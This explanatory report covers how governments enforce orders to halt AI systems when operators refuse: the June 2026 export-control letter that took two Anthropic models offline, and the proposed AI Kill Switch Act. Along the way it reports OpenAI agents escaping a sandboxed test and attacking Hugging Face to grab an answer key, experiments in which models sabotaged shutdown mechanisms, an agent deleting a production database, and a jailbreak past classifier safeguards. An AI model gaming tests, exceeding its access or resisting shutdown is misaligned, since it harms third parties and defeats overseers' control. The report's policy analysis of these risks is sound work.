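# Enforcing a government order to shut down AI systems when the operator refuses

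## What a halt order requires and how an operator can fail to obey it

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop running, training or offering an AI system. It goes to the operator, meaning whoever controls the running system or its site. This may be the company that developed the model, a cloud company that rents out computers, or the owner of the data centre that houses them. Officials rely on the operator to carry out the order, but the operator may refuse, stall, comply only in part or be unable to comply. Officials then need another way to stop the system.

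Governments have little practice at enforcing orders to shut down AI systems. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to take two models offline within hours. Because Anthropic complied, officials never had to show what they would do if a company refused.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of those apply to systems already in operation. A Korean statute lets the head of any central government agency order an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless the recipient has good cause to decline. Vietnamese agencies may require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. The European Union's AI Act requires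 high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives control of it to the firms that use the systems; public authorities have powers over whether a system stays on the market.

### What the order can target

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers produce it in a training run, in which many chips process enormous amounts of data for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Any suitable group of computers can load the weights and run a copy, and a popular service runs many copies at once. An order to "stop the model" can therefore mean several things.

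The mildest order closes public access. The operator disables the website and the interface through which other companies' software sends requests, but its own staff can keep using the model. An order to stop all running copies also covers internal use and testing. When agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test in July 2026, at least one of the models involved had not yet been released to the public, so closing public access would not have stopped that model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, separately lists stopping inference, terminating users' access, suspending a particular account or pattern of use, and shutting the technology down.

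A training run has no users, so cutting off access does not stop it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities, since limits on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists. A halted run is also easy to restart, because developers save their progress at intervals and can resume from the last saved point, on other machines if necessary. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was meant to cover all of this by defining a "full shutdown" to include the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control.

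The least selective halt order closes a whole data centre. This stops everything running there, including the work of customers uninvolved in the dispute, but does not affect copies of the AI system in other buildings.

AI agents complicate each of these targets. An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions by sending messages, placing orders or changing files. The two often run on different companies' servers. Perez points out that if the operator stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received, and a halt cannot undo a payment or message already sent. An order that names only "the model" can leave part of the activity running even if the operator obeys it fully.

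### Refusal, delay, partial compliance, concealment and inability

Open refusal, where the operator can stop the system but decides not to, is the simplest case legally. A fine or the threat of jail may change that decision if it outweighs what the firm expects to gain by continuing. But these penalties take time to work, and a firm that believes it is right may hold out.

Delay during litigation looks similar from outside because the system keeps running, but the operator is using a right that most legal systems protect, and punishing it for going to court would be hard to defend. The main questions are whether the challenge suspends the order and how fast a judge rules. Courts sometimes side with the challenger. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, and a district court blocked it as too sweeping.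 The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction covered only the original moratorium. Perez concludes from the case that the injunction blocked one order but left intact the department's power to issue another.

Partial compliance may be deliberate evasion or an honest misunderstanding. A company might close its public service but continue a training run, or shut down the copies it hosts but forget those on a cloud partner's servers. A heavier fine is a poor remedy if officials never clearly specified what had to stop. They need to issue a precise order and have a way to check the result. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the company would have to confirm that it had carried out an order, and the government would then verify this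 through an audit, an inspection or telemetry (operating data that computers report automatically).

Pressure can't work on an operator that hides its disobedience until someone discovers it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and only afterwards did the company receive a $2.8 billion penalty, in 2017, and two individuals receive prison terms of forty and eighty-four months. If an operator reports a shutdown but secretly keeps its systems running, officials first need evidence. Possible sources listed by Barnett and colleagues include inspections, protected channels for whistleblowers and outside measurements of a data centre's workload. Once officials have the evidence, a search warrant and criminal charges are more suitable than another order, because the firm has already lied about obeying the last one.

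An operator that is unable to obey poses a different problem from one that refuses, because no incentive can make it comply. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a test of their hacking skills, and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If the attack had still been under way during those four days, OpenAI could have received a halt order without knowing it had anything to stop. A penalty set in advance could have encouraged better controls, but a daily fine during the emergency would not have helped.

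Officials facing an operator in that position need engineers and the cooperation of anyone else who can cut off the system's accounts, network or power. Barnett and colleagues think shutting down a system is technically fairly straightforward while it remains inside data centres. They are unsure that anyone could stop copies that have spread across personal computers, and one of the ideas they suggest researching is shutting down parts of the electricity grid.

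A system might also resist being shut down. Perez reports experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97 per cent of runs. The set-ups were artificial, so the results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. A model's output has no effect until a program acts on it, and staff can stop the program by conventional means, such as revoking its passwords. The danger is greatest where the system itself has access to those controls.

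In practice the categories are hard to tell apart, and a company that refuses to comply has an obvious reason to claim that it can't. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defenses—Inability Versus Refusal to Comply*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, a good-faith inability to obey a court's decree is a complete defence to criminal contempt, but the defendant has to demonstrate it, at least after some initial showing.

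### The legal tools in plain words

A ministry or regulator issues an agency order directly, and needs no judge's prior approval where a statute grants it the power. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2019, with immediate effect, allowing only aircraft already in the air to fly on and land. Other agencies need a court order. Perez notes that US workplace-safety inspectors cannot shut a plant themselves, even when workers' lives are at immediate risk; the Labor Department has to ask a federal judge.

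An operator that breaks an agency order can face a civil penalty, which is a fine that an agency or court imposes without a criminal conviction. The European Commission, for example, can order the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it, and can fine one that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company or a person can also face criminal charges, which may lead to prison. Prosecution usually takes months or years, so in an emergency criminal charges are useful mainly as a threat.

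A court can issue an injunction, which orders someone to do or stop doing something. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency version that a US judge can grant before a full hearing. Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, a law firm's guide to the federal rule, explains that a judge may issue one without notice to the other side only if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before that side could be heard. Such an order lasts at most fourteen days unless the court extends it.

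Under the same rule, as given in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an injunction binds only the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and others in "active concert or participation" with them, and only if they have actual notice of it. An injunction against a developer might therefore not bind an independent company that owns the building, so a government that needs to act quickly would do well to name both.

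Disobeying a court order is contempt of court. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, civil contempt serves to coerce or to compensate and needs no jury, so a judge can impose it comparatively quickly. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. In 1966, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the case of witnesses whom a judge had jailed until they answered a grand jury's questions. It held that imprisonment to force compliance is justified only if the person is able to comply. Under that rule, a judge could not jail an executive to force a shutdown if the executive had lost control of the system.

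A stay suspends an order while someone challenges it. A warrant is a judge's authorisation for officers to search a place, seize property or arrest a person. Officers usually use one to secure evidence or a suspect, but seizing a server also shuts it down.

Most of these tools depend on the operator deciding to comply. Even a law giving Washington an AI kill switch would rely on the cooperation of private companies, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) observes, because the companies would have to carry out the technical steps. The alternative is a direct action power, which legally authorizes officials to stop an activity themselves. To use this power against an AI system, officials have to know what to switch off.

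### What keeps an AI data centre running

A large AI data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, usually from the grid through a high-voltage connection and the site's own transformers. If that supply fails, batteries immediately power the site while generators start. This backup system is designed for blackouts, but it can also keep the computers running after a government has told the utility to disconnect the site, for as long as the fuel lasts.

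The chips turn nearly all of that electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and fans carry away. If they stop, densely packed AI chips slow down or switch themselves off within minutes, so cutting the cooling would also halt the computing, at some risk of damaging the equipment.

Fibre-optic links connect the site to its users and to other data centres, often over several separate routes. Cutting all of them ends public access and disconnects any AI agent running there from outside systems. It does not stop computation, and a training run inside a single building can in principle continue without an outside connection.

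The people who control an AI system may not be in the building that houses it. Remote administrators start, stop and move workloads over the network. Technicians in the building replace parts and maintain the power and cooling, and may have no access to the software that customers run. An official who arrives with a valid order may find nobody inside who can stop a particular model, though somebody can probably cut the power to a room. Meanwhile, an administrator abroad could be copying the model's weights to another site.

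### Why one model may run at many companies' sites

Because a model's weights are a file, an operator can copy them to any data centre with suitable chips. Developers keep copies in several places to serve more users, reduce delays and keep running if one site fails. Many rent the machines they use. Rozenshtein notes, for example, that Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power. Some developers also publish their weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, and an order to the developer will not recall it.

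Perez identifies six places to interrupt an agent, and different parties typically control them. The model's developer controls the model and the servers that run it. The business using the agent controls the agent's access to outside tools and, sometimes through a cloud company, the server that runs the agent's program. Chip makers or regulators have some influence over the processors, and a utility or the data centre controls the power. None of the AI laws in force that Perez examined covers the servers, the processors or the power.

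The engineering that makes AI services reliable also makes them hard to halt. *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article in the financial-technology trade publication A-Team Insight, describes how traffic may move to another region, backup environments may start up, and queued tasks may continue when one data centre goes offline. Because software does this automatically, an operator can fail to obey a halt order without anyone deciding to defy the government.

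### Four parts of the time to effect

Time to effect is the time from the decision to halt a system until it has stopped. It has four parts: finding legal authority, issuing the order, physically carrying it out and overcoming resistance. It doesn't include the days or weeks in which officials notice a danger and argue about it before deciding.

Finding the authority to stop an AI system can take longer than expected. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found that in about 80 per cent of them nothing stopped the system. In 632 incidents, a stop was possible only if someone first supplied what was missing, which was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. For agents and other highly autonomous systems, technology was missing in 30 cases out of 35. These proportions are rough because two language models did the initial sorting and the large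 legal share depends heavily on Perez's choice to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap.

In a hypothetical case, a ministry decides to halt a model that runs in a single data centre, and the operator refuses.

| Part | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finding legal authority | Lawyers identify a statute that covers the system | 5 |
| Issuing the order | Officials draft, sign and deliver it | 1 |
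| Overcoming resistance | The operator refuses until a court orders it to comply | 72 |
| Physical execution | Engineers shut down the servers | 0.5 |

The total is 78.5 hours, and nearly all of it comes from the operator's refusal. An off switch that worked instantly would save half an hour, while a court that ruled in 12 hours would bring the total down to 18.5. If the operator obeyed at once, the model would stop after 6.5 hours, and the search for a statute would become the slowest part. Some steps can overlap, since lawyers can prepare the court papers while officials are still drafting the order, but the halt will still take at least as long as the longest single step.

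## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, two AI models went offline much faster than the one in that hypothetical case, because their operator obeyed. Anthropic cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 less than five hours after receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department. Earlier that day, officials had asked the company to withdraw the models, without success. The letter relied on an untested reading of export law, and the department withdrew it eighteen days later without any court having ruled on it.

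### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

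Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found one within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, brought it up on Thursday, June 11, during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

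On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the latest model, an administration official said. According to Axios' source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. The models were still running when the deadline passed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

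If the 1 p.m. call marks the decision to halt the models, it took effect about nine hours later. Anthropic received a binding order after about four hours and twenty minutes, then took roughly another four hours and forty minutes to comply. Officials may have found a legal authority quickly because someone had already been looking for one. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

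### Two accounts of the informal request

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, gave the administration's version in a post on X the next day. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails, and that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote, according to New Kerala (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks added that the administration had imposed the export control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic patched the flaw.

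Anthropic did not mention such a request in either of its two public statements. Its side of the story comes from unnamed sources, one of whom told Herrera and Nolan that Friday's warning was the first sign that the government saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. The two sides agree that officials asked and that the models stayed online, but disagree about how much time and information the company had. If talks had already gone on for hours before the 1 p.m. call, as the administration official said, Anthropic had more than 90 minutes to think, though the extra time was of little use if nobody had told it what the threat was.

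Anthropic had a choice between fixing and withdrawing, but withdrawal was probably the only demand it could have met by mid-afternoon, since it did not announce a fix until June 30.

Anthropic and Sacks also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Sacks objected in his post the next day that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and found it hard to understand how a company that had described Mythos in similar terms could deny that the jailbreak was serious. On June 30, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said every other model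 it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it tested, so others can check the claim. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On the public evidence, the jailbreak looks minor. But officials had only about a day to judge it, and Anthropic itself had called the unrestricted model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release.

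On other occasions, companies restricted access to their models at the government's request. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that several weeks earlier the government had asked the company to cut off a telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic quickly did so. Two weeks after the June 12 letter, OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-5.6. DW reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners.

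| Date in 2026 | What officials wanted | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several weeks before June 12 | Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications firm | Request | Anthropic quickly did so |
| June 12, until mid-afternoon | Anthropic to fix or withdraw its new models | Request with a 90-minute deadline | The models stayed online |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic to stop all access by foreign nationals without a licence | Binding letter with threatened penalties | Both models offline by about 10 p.m. |
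| By June 26 | OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners | Request | OpenAI agreed |

Anthropic agreed to a request that meant losing a single customer but resisted one that would have meant losing its most important product. OpenAI's case is harder to interpret, because by late June every developer knew what might follow a refusal. After the shutdown, one person familiar with the matter had told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House."

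### How a licence requirement became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, uses these letters to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a given export. They take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never one as broad as this.

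Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main sentence. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an individually validated licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis for most US controls on civilian technology with military uses. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets the Bureau of Industry and Security inform a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a "military-intelligence end use". *Restrictions on exports,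 reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the regulation that contains this provision, limits it to China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Officials review licence applications under the regulation with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little hope of restoring the models quickly by applying.

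*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, says that Lutnick named this risk in the letter. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

The deemed-export rule extended the ban to people inside the United States. The rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organization formed outside the country. If a reply from Fable 5 counts as a release, then answering a French engineer's question in San Francisco is an export to France. The same applies to Anthropic's foreign staff.

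Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality to obey the order and keep serving Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. An operator that already checked its users' passports could have kept much of its service running.

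### The penalties behind the letter

Lutnick warned in the letter that Anthropic could face criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export control, a wilful violation is punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The section also covers people who help with a violation, so an engineer or a cloud company that knowingly kept the models available could be at risk. After a conviction, the offender forfeits property used in the violation and the proceeds from it.

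The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page lists the maximum civil fine, as of January 2025, as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Because Anthropic complied, nobody had to decide whether each foreign user, or even each reply, would count as a separate violation. A thousand violations at the fixed maximum would cost about $374 million, a large fine but a small fraction of the $965 billion at which investors had recently valued the company. Prison was probably the more serious threat to the people deciding whether to comply.

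The department can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from any part in transactions covered by the export regulations and bars other businesses from export transactions with it. After certain criminal convictions, such a ban can last up to ten years. To stop a violation that is under way or imminent, the department can issue a temporary denial order without hearing the company first, for up to 180 days at a time.

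Of these penalties, officials could have imposed only the temporary denial order within hours on the night of June 12. A civil fine requires notice and the opportunity for a hearing, and a conviction normally requires a trial or a guilty plea. A denial order would have severely harmed Anthropic, which sells access to its models around the world.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

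The law is clearest when someone has access to the weights. Rozenshtein describes the weights as the technology itself, and giving a foreign employee access to them probably counts as releasing that technology. But people who use Fable 5 never receive the weights. They send a question over the internet to a computer that Anthropic controls and get text back.

The Commerce Department's past guidance suggests remote access to a model is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites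 a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that is merely in doubt.

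The government could argue that access to a model slowly transfers its technology, if enough answers can pass on what the model has learned. In a process called distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied capabilities this way. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, the version that computers run. That exclusion applies even though engineers can laboriously work back from object code to source code.

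Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, based on the models' replies rather than the models themselves. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some equipment and software for cyberattacks is already controlled, so a reply that helps someone build such a tool might itself be controlled technology, and the user plainly receives it. However, the letter restricts the two models themselves and does not specify which controlled items they would help anyone make. Most replies have nothing to do with hacking. To justify a complete ban on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous replies. The legal question would then depend on the technical question of how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

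Even if access is an export, the letter had other weaknesses. The regulation it cites concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the ban also covered Canadians and Britons. The department might answer that the regulation also mentions diversion, and that a user in a friendly country can pass replies on. Mayer Brown still calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The regulations also exempt software already in wide public circulation, which Harvard Law Review considers a plausible defence for Anthropic. The order might also have faced a First Amendment challenge, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

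Four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out for identifying emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

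Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, had found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The case against the department looks stronger for ordinary users, because the department's theory contradicts its own guidance, but the department might well have won on foreign staff with access to the weights.

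### The lawsuit and the withdrawal

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the government over the order in federal court in Washington on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. The company employs developers who work from Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion said in its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that Anthropic had acted "under threat of enforcement consequences". The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement.

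By then the models had been offline for eleven days, and the government and Anthropic were close to a settlement. Anthropic's technical staff had been meeting officials since the weekend after the shutdown. For some time it was unclear what would satisfy the government. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed, while an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

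On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Public access returned the next day.

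By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It had also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, report significant jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. These promises went beyond what officials had asked for on June 12, which was a repair or a withdrawal.

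Legion dropped its case once access was back. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal left that question open. A legally doubtful order can be very effective in the short run. The models stopped the same evening, and only a stay or an injunction could have restored them while the dispute continued.

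### What the order left alone

The letter did not prohibit US citizens and permanent residents from using the models, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. It also gave officials no obvious way to stop a training run that involved only American staff, because such a run would have transferred nothing to a foreign person. Anthropic did not have to delete the weights or switch off the chips that ran them. The government obtained the mildest kind of halt described in the previous section, the closing of public access, and the closure was broader than the government had formally requested.

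Export law would work poorly against a system like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because an order about who may use a model does not address what the model does on its own. The AI Kill Switch Act would fix this by letting officials order a halt to inference itself.

Anthropic's quick compliance is also weak evidence of how a firm determined to refuse would behave. The company had recently filed for a stock-market listing, and openly defying a federal order would have endangered it. It was already in court against the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and had good reason to avoid a second dispute. It described the order as a misunderstanding and was working to restore access as soon as possible. It had also said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though under a fairer process than this one. A firm that expected a permanent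 ban, or that had nothing else to sell, would have much stronger reasons to refuse.

If a firm ignored the first order, a temporary denial order would be the natural next step. It would mainly affect suppliers and partners abroad, which would have to stop dealing with the firm. But the firm could ignore this order too, and the order would not stop it from serving Americans.

The statute does contain a power that comes closer to direct action. The department's agents may search for and seize controlled items "in any form", execute warrants and make arrests, and in principle they could seize the servers that hold a model's weights. The power covers only items under export control, however, so a judge considering a warrant would have to address the question that the Legion case left unanswered. Agents would also have to find the right machines, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all been offering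 Fable 5 through their own cloud services.

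## The AI Kill Switch Act: daily fines for defying a shutdown order

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would create a power specifically for AI emergencies, so the government would not have to improvise with export law as it did in June 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or stop a model, and the department could fine a company that defied the order up to $20 million a day. But it could impose the fine only after a hearing, and the bill doesn't let officials stop a model themselves. If a company kept refusing, the government's fastest option would be to sue.

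### The breach behind the bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking in a sandbox, an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. Lieu explains in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026) that the quickest way to pass was to find the answer key, so the agents broke out and took tens of thousands of actions to get it from Hugging Face's servers.

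According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, weeks before the breach. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

Lieu bases his case for the bill as much on the June export order as on the breach. He says Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument", with no risk thresholds set in advance and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He points out that regulators can already order contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market. His best argument is the one about procedure, because a statute would settle in advance who may give the order, which the dispute over Fable 5 left open.

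The sponsors also cite AI Policy Institute polling in which 86 per cent of voters supported making companies keep the ability to shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Requiring that ability is a smaller step than letting the government order companies to use it.

The bill has been in the House Homeland Security Committee since July. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the session between the November election and the new year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the bill lapses when the new Congress convenes on January 3, and he would have to reintroduce it. He would be in a stronger position to do so, because House Democrats, who will then hold the majority, elected him chair of their caucus in November. *Incoming Caucus Chair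 Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Lieu said on December 1 he expected more hearings and votes on AI under Democratic control. He is also preparing a wider bill on safety, testing and disclosure.

Prospects in the Senate look poor. In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track a separate AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that senators of both parties told the Associated Press that same week that no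 AI bill would move. Another possible route is the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on AI oversight. After the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to that bill, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

### Which companies and models it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a "covered technology" as an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, valued at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" must operate such a system or a product that incorporates one, offer the system to third parties, and have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

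The revenue condition is ambiguous for new models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means that model alone, the law would not have covered Anthropic when the government wanted Fable 5 withdrawn. If it means all of a company's large models together, the law would have covered Anthropic as long as its older models had earned enough. The Department of Homeland Security could settle this by regulation, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

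A cloud company that only rents out computers would not meet these conditions, but one that sells access to a developer's model as its own hosted service might if it earned enough from doing so.

The bill deliberately omits models with published weights. Rep. Ted Lieu said in an August CNBC interview, summarised in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that the bill as written would not affect them. He called these models a difficult problem because the developer can no longer fix them.

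### What has to happen before an order

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines this as any of the following, outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down the technology, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
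- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

This last definition is very broad. The bill's text requires neither risk nor damage, although *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the definition as covering a "risky action" that the developer did not intend. Lieu gives the example of an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a problem with login details. If that agent ran on a covered model, the department could arguably call the deletion a loss of control. The main restraint is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

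Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that proposals for AI kill switches leave unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. H.R. 9917 specifies who would use one but leaves the department a great deal of discretion over when.

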